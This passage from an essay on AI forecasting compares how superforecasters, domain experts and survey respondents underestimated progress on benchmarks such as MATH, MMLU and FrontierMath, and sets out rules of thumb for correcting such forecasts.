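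Frequent releases make progress smoother only if each one raises the record by a small amount. Nobody seems to have published a count of record-setting releases for 2025 and 2026, but the benchmarks in the forecasts for the end of 2025 give some idea of how large the gains were. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The final figure, according to Epoch AI, was 40.7%, so one announcement accounted for about 60% of the rise over thirteen months. On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose from 55% to 71.7% during the seven weeks in which people could enter forecasts, which was almost two-thirds of the total rise to 80.9%. By this measure, the gains were more concentrated than on MMLU between 2020 and 2023, where no single model contributed more than about a quarter of the rise.

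Forecasts made in 2026 have run into the same difficulty. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews its author's mid-January predictions for the year. One was for the 50% time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. By early March that prediction already looked clearly too low. An unlucky deadline can't explain this, because almost ten months of the forecast period remained.

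## Missing information or poor judgment: comparing groups of forecasters

Ajeya Cotra, who made that January prediction, follows AI closely for a living, so it is very unlikely that she missed because she lacked general information. The forecasters of 2021 and 2022 might have missed for that reason. They did not foresee new techniques or the amount of spending, and they did not know about unpublished models. Extrapolating in a straight line and staying close to the current record are errors of judgment, which people can make even when they have all the facts.

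If forecasters underpredicted progress because they lacked information, people close to AI research should have done better than generalists, and the error should have faded as the facts came out. If the cause was poor judgment, even informed people should have underpredicted progress, and the error should have persisted after the facts were known.

Missing information and poor judgment each explain part of the error. AI experts did better than superforecasters, and superforecasters raised their forecasts a lot once they learned of Minerva. But the experts' forecasts were also too low, and many well-informed people were still predicting too little progress in 2026.

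### Superforecasters and experts in the XPT

The XPT allows the most direct comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions over the same months. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on subjects such as nuclear weapons or biological risks. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them. There were prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

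The typical first forecast dates from July 2022 and the typical final one from October. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in*, the superforecasters' first 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. Google had already published Minerva's score of 50.3% at the end of June. Anyone who knew about that score and still answered 55% was 95% sure that the record would rise by less than five points in about two years, so presumably many of them didn't know. Steinhardt allowed that they might have run out of time, but thought the number also showed poor intuitions. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

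The superforecasters' final forecasts for MATH were far higher than their earlier ones. Such a change was unusual for the tournament. The organisers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other. One published score seems to have changed forecasts more than months of argument did on most other questions, as the missing-information account predicts.

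The final forecasts were still too low. The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was below 95% and more than 15 points above their median, so their median must have been below 80%. The record was 94.8% when Barnett's question closed at the end of 2024.

On MMLU, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was about 90%, meaning they gave a one-in-twenty chance that the record would be higher. GPT-4 scored 86.4% less than five months after the tournament closed, which put the record within four points of that level with most of the forecast period still to come. The 90% figure is inferred from Steinhardt. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for 2024 was 90.2%, and it gave an even chance that the record would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so the two levels were about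 the same.

Steinhardt quotes a participant who cited the first Hypermind results, 50.3% against a forecast of 12.7%, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". So by October, at least some tournament participants knew about Minerva and that earlier forecasters had been much too cautious.

Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments suggests why this was not enough. Participants who argued for fast progress cited impressive recent results and noted that progress had beaten earlier predictions. Others had the same facts but replied that this argument gave too much weight to the recent past, or that the relationship between scale and performance might break down without new breakthroughs.

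Some answers also depended on how the organisers worded the question. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave at least a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. But about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, or by 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain gaps that large, and neither can missing information, because the same people answered both questions.

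### The probability given to what happened

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score the short-range questions. Four of them concerned AI performance. Three were on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long texts), and the fourth was on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Ratio |
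|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Superforecasters gave AI about a 1 in 43 chance of reaching gold standard at the Olympiad as early as it did. The probability given for a test score, however, must refer to a range of scores, because the probability of any exact score is practically zero. It may be the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities would average 50% over many questions and fall below 10% on one question in ten.

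The figure could also be the probability of landing in some band around the result, in which case a low figure is weaker evidence of a bad forecast. A bell curve centred on the outcome, with a standard deviation of ten points, puts only 38% of its probability within five points of it. The comparison between the groups holds under either interpretation, and the Institute says separately that the scores were much higher than people expected.

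(The experts' 21.4% for MATH is hard to square with their 95th percentile of 95%, which leaves only about a 5% chance for a score as high as 94.8%. Perhaps a few bold experts pulled up an average, or the Institute counted a lower score as the record.)

Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes that the outcomes are independent, and all four depend on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts' forecasts by only between two and four to one.

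The expert group was also very small. Hadshar gives no count for the benchmark questions, but only five and nine AI experts answered two questions about when advanced AI would arrive, compared with around 30 superforecasters, so a single expert's answer could set the median. The experts who stayed to the end may also have been atypical. A commenter on the Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who remained were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement expect rapid AI progress.

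### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

One might suspect that forecasters, and superforecasters above all, are just slow to believe in new technology. The XPT's climate questions count against this, because on them both groups expected too much:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
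| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The forecasts for carbon capture were 32 and 60 times too high. Forecasts that stayed close to the present value would not have been that high, so anchoring can't be a fixed habit of these forecasters either.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Part of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from enthusiasm for a field that happened to do well. Different specialists may have answered the two sets of questions, and there were only two climate outcomes, but the overall scores are consistent with this explanation. Across all 38 resolved questions, the best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the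 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The information account may explain why the same forecaster could overpredict progress in hydrogen and carbon capture but underpredict it in AI. Companies and governments announce hydrogen and carbon-capture plants years in advance, and a forecaster who assumes they will all be built as announced will expect too much. AI laboratories mostly keep unfinished models to themselves, so a forecaster relying on public information could expect too little.

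### Steinhardt's ranking

In August 2023, Steinhardt compared five sets of forecasts for MATH and MMLU. He ranked the Metaculus crowd first, about level with his own forecasts, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind.

This reversed his impression of a year earlier, when he thought machine-learning researchers had expected even less progress than Hypermind's crowd. He suggested two reasons for the change. Experts who register a forecast are probably better at forecasting than those who don't. The XPT's experts also put in more effort, since they gave formal numbers and had a little money at stake, while his earlier impression came from hallway conversations. He concluded that expert forecasts deserve more trust when the experts have incentives and some training. If effort made the difference, the researchers of 2021 already knew enough to forecast better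 but had not used that knowledge.

The timing of the forecasts complicates the comparison. Hypermind's crowd came last despite having a month longer than Metaculus and Steinhardt. The XPT's participants had until October. Hypermind's last place also depends entirely on MMLU. On MATH, Steinhardt thought Hypermind's 2023 forecast was better than his own, because it was narrower and still contained the result.

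The XPT's place in the ranking was provisional, because its questions were about 2024 and 2030. Steinhardt judged its forecasts against Metaculus forecasts from August 2023, which were made with an extra year of data. This is slightly circular, as Metaculus was one of the groups he was ranking. On MATH, the 2024 results support his ranking. The record was 91.1% in June and 94.8% in December. Metaculus's median forecast of 88.9% and the experts' forecast of 80% were both too low, but Metaculus was closer.

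Steinhardt's median for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as the experts', but he set his 95th percentile at 97.5%, compared with their 95%, and attributed the difference to having more practice at calibration. People with similar knowledge can evidently give nearly the same median and still differ in how much uncertainty they allow for.

Experts who had not recorded forecasts also reported being surprised. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra and Piper, 2023) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning, telling a US Senate committee that progress had surprised him and many others. Cotra had also spoken to many researchers who had used the free version of ChatGPT and were still surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning. Recollections of surprise are weaker evidence than recorded forecasts, but these people had access to the research.

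### Forecasts for the end of 2025

If poor judgment caused the underprediction, it should have continued even after forecasters had several years of misses to learn from. Two later sets of forecasts appear to give conflicting evidence on whether it did.

The survey that Epoch AI analysed came from AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mostly through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. This well-informed group did not consistently predict too high or too low. Its median forecasts were very close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench.

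Two of these results are less impressive than they first appear. The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but it combined forecasts that were far too low, made before OpenAI announced o3, with later ones that were somewhat too high. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI thought other leading models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

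The respondents' written reasons show both kinds of error. On Cybench, some judged the tasks hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others wrongly expected laboratories to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents avoided the mistake of extending the trend in a straight line. They argued that the record had reached the steep part of the S-curve and would soon approach its ceiling of around 90%, but it stopped at 80.9%.

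Optimism about AI in general did not make people more accurate. Respondents who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

### Todd's scoring of later forecasts

Todd (2026) makes a wider comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scoring forecasts by several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. One would expect this order if information mattered, since company leaders know about unreleased models. But they also have commercial reasons to sound confident, so their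 bold predictions may not reflect better knowledge.

Many of the forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. With that many experts, a handful of unusual ones cannot determine the results as they could in the XPT.

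The panel was far too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects a record of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. (Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, presumably on a different set of problems.)

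Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most other members' forecasts. The top score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the winter of 2024–25, the median forecast of AI Digest's respondents was already 40% for the end of 2025. More than half a year later, most of the panel expected less than 40% even for the end of 2026. Unless the panel's question had stricter rules, its members made worse forecasts than AI Digest's respondents despite having more evidence.

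Much of the apparent conflict between the two sources therefore comes from differences in who answered. AI Digest's readers follow AI closely and expect it to move fast, while the panel includes economists and policy specialists. The two sources also agree that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. AI Digest's respondents expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. A year later, Todd found that superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

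AI 2027 was among the boldest forecasts, and progress has been slower than it predicted. As of July 2026, the AI Futures Project estimates that progress has run at about 75% of the scenario's pace, up from its earlier estimate of 65%. So people could still predict too much progress, but only by starting from a scenario that almost everybody else considered extreme.

The sources disagree on whether following AI closely is enough to forecast it well. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Publishing AI research evidently didn't prepare the respondents for this. Todd, who follows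 forecasts of AI progress closely, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd's account of his own errors is the best description of poor judgment by an informed person. He knew in early 2025 that progress had sped up the year before, but was unsure the faster pace would last, and often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Some XPT participants had similarly discounted the recent past in 2022. Todd also misjudged how low scores grow. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, when it is much closer to one from 10% to 20%. (In log-odds, the three rises are 0.71, 0.20 and 0.81.) He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

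### Superforecasters catch up with the experts

By the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the panel no longer expected slower progress than experts on software tasks. The panel forecast METR's time horizon, this time requiring AI systems to complete tasks 80% of the time (METR is an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

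| Group | Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That rise was more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of December. The difference between experts and superforecasters had almost disappeared on the year-end question, as expected under the information account, but both groups' forecasts again looked too low.

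Cotra, too, underestimated progress despite knowing the benchmark well. She came third out of 421 in AI Digest's survey and now works at METR, as she notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Besides her software forecasts, she had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Within months she thought this prediction had failed too, although Planned Obsolescence later called the result more ambiguous. She knew the benchmarks, the recent trend and her own record of underestimating it, but in January she may not have known about the models that laboratories were about to release.

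## Rules of thumb for correcting forecasts

A forecaster who knows about a bias, as Cotra did, still has to work out how far to adjust a particular number, and the five explanations for the misses of 2022 and 2023 require different corrections. Jacob Steinhardt tried several of these corrections in July 2022, when he forecast the MATH and MMLU records for June 2023 and published his reasoning.

### A rule for each explanation

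Forecasters who would otherwise extend accuracy in a straight line can convert past scores to log-odds, extend the line there and convert the result back. On a multiple-choice test, they should first correct the scores for guessing. The forecast also needs a realistic ceiling. In the survey about 2025, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, although all the models Epoch AI had run on that benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest possible average implied by the survey's background notes.

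In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published forecasts for three of the survey's benchmarks. They drew a straight line through the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, then used an S-curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score.

| Benchmark | S-curve forecast for January 2026 | Survey's median for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
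|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve did slightly better than the survey on the first two benchmarks and much worse on the third. It erred in the same direction as the survey each time. The RE-Bench forecast was at a disadvantage because it used scores from tests in which nobody had tried hard to get the best out of the models. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that they had not accounted for the new reasoning models.

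A curve that fits past scores well can still forecast poorly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted an S-curve to accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, during the first 80,000 steps of training. The curve matched those scores well but overestimated accuracy by about 11 points at step 1.4 million.

To avoid anchoring, a forecaster can write down how fast scores rose on comparable benchmarks before looking at the current record. For a benchmark with few scores, Ho and colleagues suggest extrapolating general capability, measured across many benchmarks, and working out the score from that. Cotra did something similar in January 2026. Epoch AI's combined index stood at 154 and was rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169 for the end of the year. That corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath without its hardest tier, but she lowered her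 forecast to about 80% because progress usually slows near the top. The record was 94% by September, so her forecast was too low, but it was much closer than the 32% Todd had predicted five months earlier, though the record was lower then.

To account for unforeseen techniques, a forecaster can list the improvements that the record holder has not used, multiply each one's estimated gain by the chance that an eligible model will use it in time, and add up the results. The forecaster then adds an allowance for improvements that nobody has thought of. For example, a calculator had raised PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 4 points. Steinhardt thought there was about a 50% chance that somebody would try one on MATH, provided a large laboratory worked on mathematics at all. If the gain carried over, the calculator would add about 2 points to the forecast.

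Whether a result counts under a benchmark's rules can matter more to a forecast than the technique that produced it. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, almost 15 points above the June record. Someone who helped build MATH objected that the test was meant to exclude calculators, while others saw nothing in the published rules against them.

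A long list of possibilities can also make a forecast too high. Hickman, in *How Not To Predict The Future*, recalls forecasting in September 2022 whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She thought of many ways he might lose the post, gave each a small probability, and arrived at a 72% chance that he would stay. The crowd was at 94%, and he stayed. Unlikely routes are easy to invent, and because it's hard to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, their total can come out too high. A list of twenty techniques that might each add a point to a benchmark score can inflate a forecast in the same way.

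Forecasters who neglect growth in investment can correct for it by forecasting the largest training run first and the score second. In July 2022 the largest published run was PaLM's, and training compute was growing about 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run of June 2023 would use about 20 times as much compute as Chinchilla's. If developers used the extra compute as efficiently as DeepMind had, the two slopes estimated from older models would imply an MMLU record of 78% to 86%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so this rule would have worked well for MMLU, though it would have been nearly useless for MATH a year earlier.

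Compute is not always the best starting point, however. Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the scores of later leading ones. Typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
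| One number summarising other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on models' release dates gave the two best results, probably because release dates reflect better methods as well as bigger budgets. They are also public, whereas companies now rarely disclose their compute. But some test periods were as short as two months, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts would be several years ahead.

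When releases are irregular, a forecast should combine the probability of no new record with a wide range of possible scores if one is set.

### Steinhardt's forecast for MATH

When Steinhardt and his students met in July 2022, the MATH record was Minerva's 50.3%. They considered the next year from several angles:

| Angle | Implied record in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Possible improvements to Minerva | 71% |
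| Recent trend, slowed to 60% of its pace | 71% |
| Errors that looked fixable | 65% to 80% |
| No important new model (12% chance) | 50% to 55% |

The first figure was conditional on Google or another large organisation trying to improve on Minerva. In that case, Steinhardt gave a one-in-four chance of a gain below 14 points, an even chance of more than 21, and a one-in-five chance of more than 28.

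For the second estimate, the record would have reached 85.1% at the recent pace. Gains on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so the group guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its former speed. The result matched the first figure exactly, but this is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates, because the same people chose the 60% in the same meeting. Half speed would have given 68%, and three-quarters speed 76%.

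The third approach was to examine Minerva's mistakes. The group estimated that about 30% of them were calculation errors, and that fixing these would add around 15 points and would probably be easy. Steinhardt also estimated that the largest Minerva model could get the right answer in at least one of its attempts on about 80% of the problems, so a perfect method of choosing among the attempts would raise the score by as much as 30 points.

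Adding these gains to the 21 points from the first angle would have counted some of them twice, because a better way of choosing among attempts, already the biggest item on the list of improvements, would also remove many of the calculation errors. Steinhardt treated the angles as alternative estimates of the same total and combined them by intuition, which gave a median of 71%.

A strict calculation from his first and last angles gives a slightly lower number. With a 12% chance of almost no progress, the overall median falls at the 43rd percentile of the other case, since (0.50 − 0.12)/0.88 = 43%. Interpolating between his lower quartile of 64.3% and his median of 71.3% puts that point at 69.4%. The outcome was 69.6%. Such a close match is luck, but the calculation shows that a 12% chance of a quiet year should lower the median by only about two points.

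Steinhardt had also noted that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps forecast higher. He then looked at Metaculus, where the crowd's median was 74% and its upper quartile was 83%. He raised his own median to 73% and his 80th percentile from 80% to 84%. These changes made his forecast a little worse. The outcome fell at the 41st percentile of his final distribution, but would have fallen at about the 47th percentile of his first.

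### Steinhardt's forecast for MMLU

For MMLU, Steinhardt relied more on the trend, since more people had worked on the benchmark and progress had been steadier. He started from 74.2%, the score of a hypothetical model with the strengths of both Chinchilla and Minerva. Further improvements might add 5 points, about 3 of them from better scientific and mathematical training, for a record of 79.2%. Adding a year of progress at three-quarters of the recent pace, or 10.8 points, gave 85% instead. He leaned towards 83%, then lowered his forecast to 82% because he saw an 18% chance that no new leading model would appear.

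The second route counts some progress twice. Combining the strengths of existing models is one way records rise, so the past trend already includes such gains. A forecaster who uses the trend should add it to an actual record, which gives only 78.3% (67.5 + 10.8). Steinhardt also treated the combination as certain in his starting point, though he had given it only a 65% chance.

Another error partly offset this one. Chinchilla set its record at the end of March, so the extrapolation to June 2023 should have covered fifteen months, not twelve. At 0.9 points a month, that adds 13.5 points, so correcting both errors lowers the estimate from 85% to 81%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which was higher than any of these estimates and fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's distribution.

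### What Steinhardt would do differently

In his review a year later, Steinhardt compared his list of improvements with what had happened and drew several lessons. He had forgotten that training text usually grows along with model size, and he had assumed that each new model would keep the advantages of the last. The GPT-4 version that set the MATH record had much less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, so it had probably gone backwards on that item. A list of improvements therefore needs to allow for some items getting worse.

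Other gains may be available but go unused. Better chain-of-thought prompting was public in 2022 and had worked on other benchmarks, but GPT-4's MMLU record did not rely on it, and nobody had documented an eligible score with it. Steinhardt counted this as a near miss for his reasoning. A forecaster should separately estimate the probability that a technique works and the probability that somebody will publish an eligible score with it before the deadline.

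He also suspected that companies were building some improvements into their models without reporting them. This possibility is a reason to raise a forecast, while unused gains are a reason to lower it.

His figures give a rough size for the allowance for the unknown. Of the 18 points he could account for on MATH, 2 came from extra training text and 8 from chain-of-thought training. The allowance should have been 2 points if his entry for better chain-of-thought methods counts as covering that training, and 10 if it doesn't. One year of results on one benchmark isn't enough to narrow that range.

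### Raising every forecast

A much simpler correction is to raise every forecast by the amount that earlier ones were too low. The Hypermind contest's four forecasts for June 2022 were too low by a mean of 11.6 points and a median of 6.4 points. Adding either amount to ten forecasts changes their errors as follows, where a minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Original error (points) | After adding 6.4 | After adding 11.6 |
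|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | −37.6 | −31.2 | −26.0 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | −10.4 | −4.0 | +1.2 |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | −2.3 | +4.1 | +9.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, June 2022 | +3.8 | +10.2 | +15.4 |
| MATH, June 2023 (revised) | −5.5 | +0.9 | +6.1 |
| MMLU, June 2023 (revised) | −13.9 | −7.5 | −2.3 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | −0.7 | +5.7 | +10.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | +7.1 | +13.5 | +18.7 |
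| OSWorld, end of 2025 | −12.6 | −6.2 | −1.0 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | −20.0 | −13.6 | −8.4 |

The first four rows are not a fair test, because the corrections come from them. Even there, the rule only slightly reduces the error on MATH and makes both vision forecasts worse. On adversarial CIFAR-10, it increases the error from less than 4 points to 10 or 15.

On the six later forecasts, either correction reduces the average size of the error from 10.0 points to 7.9. But the rule turns a nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath into a poor one, and the larger correction raises the SWE-bench forecast to an absurd 99.6%. Six forecasts, four of them from a single survey, can't establish that the improvement would continue.

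Outside benchmarks, the rule would usually have made forecasts worse. In the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed, forecasts of paper counts and computing hardware were already too high. When a forecast there was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

Multiplying the expected pace is more sensible than adding points, because added points can push a forecast above the benchmark's maximum score. The AI Futures Project corrects its AI 2027 scenario by measuring how fast events have moved relative to the scenario, then stretching or shrinking the rest of the timetable. The factor depends heavily on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concern compute, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

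Scaling the Hypermind forecasts by the first year's error gives a second-year prediction that is too high for MATH and too low for MMLU. In log-odds, MATH scores rose 3.9 times as fast in the first year as the crowd expected. Multiplying the crowd's forecast gain for the second year by 3.9, starting from Minerva's score, gives 91% for June 2023, which is 22 points too high. MMLU scores rose 2.2 times as fast as expected, measured from UnifiedQA's score, and the same calculation gives 80%, which is 6 points too low.

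Bold forecasts need correcting in the other direction. Todd found that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever the heads of AI companies promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

Cotra considered raising her forecasts after her 2026 predictions began to come true early. In August she estimated in Planned Obsolescence that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of schedule in mathematics, but roughly on schedule in organising events and making videos. She declined to mechanically raise her probabilities for more extreme developments, such as AI taking over AI research. She had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI systems. A correction based on them may be too large for messier tasks.

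Surprising news can also make a whole crowd of forecasters overreact. Hickman describes a question on INFER, a forecasting platform that the US government uses, about whether Myanmar would hold national elections in 2023. After the ruling junta published new election rules, the crowd's probability rose from 35% to 58% in less than a month. No further signs of an election followed, and by December the probability was near zero.

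### Wider intervals

Forecasters can also leave the median alone and widen the range around it. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, invited readers to record their expectations about AI. He remarked that people confident about the subject would have been just as confident five years earlier. The respondents' 90% intervals were too narrow. Raising the median alone will not fix this, because intervals can be too narrow whether the median is too low or too high.

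In the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, ranges meant to contain 98% of the true values contained about 70%. If the errors follow a bell curve, those ranges needed to be about 2.2 times as wide. Suppose the Hypermind crowd's 95th percentile for MATH in June 2022 was 20%, in keeping with its view that a higher score was very unlikely. Widening the crowd's range by that factor would have moved the 95th percentile to 29%, or to 33% if the widening was done in log-odds. Minerva's 50.3% would still have been far above that, so ordinary overconfidence can't account for the miss.

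For a benchmark record, nearly all the widening should go upwards, because the record can't fall.

With enough past forecasts, one can estimate the correction instead of guessing it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on AI systems that make forecasts, recommends adjusting their probabilities afterwards. One method it lists is logistic recalibration:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

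The number a moves every forecast up or down, and b makes the forecasts more or less extreme. Fitting them takes a long record of resolved questions, which forecasting systems can build quickly. Two numbers fitted only to MATH and MMLU could match both results perfectly and still be wrong about a third benchmark.

### When the rules conflict

For MATH in August 2021, extending the GPT-2 results in log-odds to a model of Minerva's size gives about 12%, while the first year of LAMBADA, the word-prediction benchmark, suggests about 49%. Which rule to use should depend on how much work has gone into the benchmark. If few people have tried it, its own scores are weak evidence and comparable benchmarks deserve more weight. Once several teams have set records over a year or two, as on MMLU by 2022, the benchmark's own trend becomes more useful.

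Most double counting comes from adjusting a trend for something it already includes. A trend in scores over time includes the usual growth in compute and the usual flow of new techniques, so a forecaster should add to it only for a change from the past, such as spending that is growing faster than before. The same error can also make a forecast too low. Steinhardt's average pace of 1.2 points a month on MMLU already included 14 months without a new record, so lowering the median for the chance of a quiet year counted part of that risk twice. This lowered his forecast by only about a point.

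It is safer to make one complete estimate from the trend and another from the list of improvements, then average them. Hickman recommends averaging for a different kind of question. She once estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several necessary steps, and got 16.1% when she divided the problem one way and 1.7% when she divided it another way. An average doesn't show such a gap, so the forecaster should widen the interval when the estimates differ that much.

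The right correction also depends on who made the forecast. By the winter of 2024–25, some of the people predicting SWE-bench Verified were already allowing for the S-curve and for labs competing hard on the benchmark. The survey's median was too high, and a correction based on the Hypermind crowd's errors in 2022 would have raised it further.
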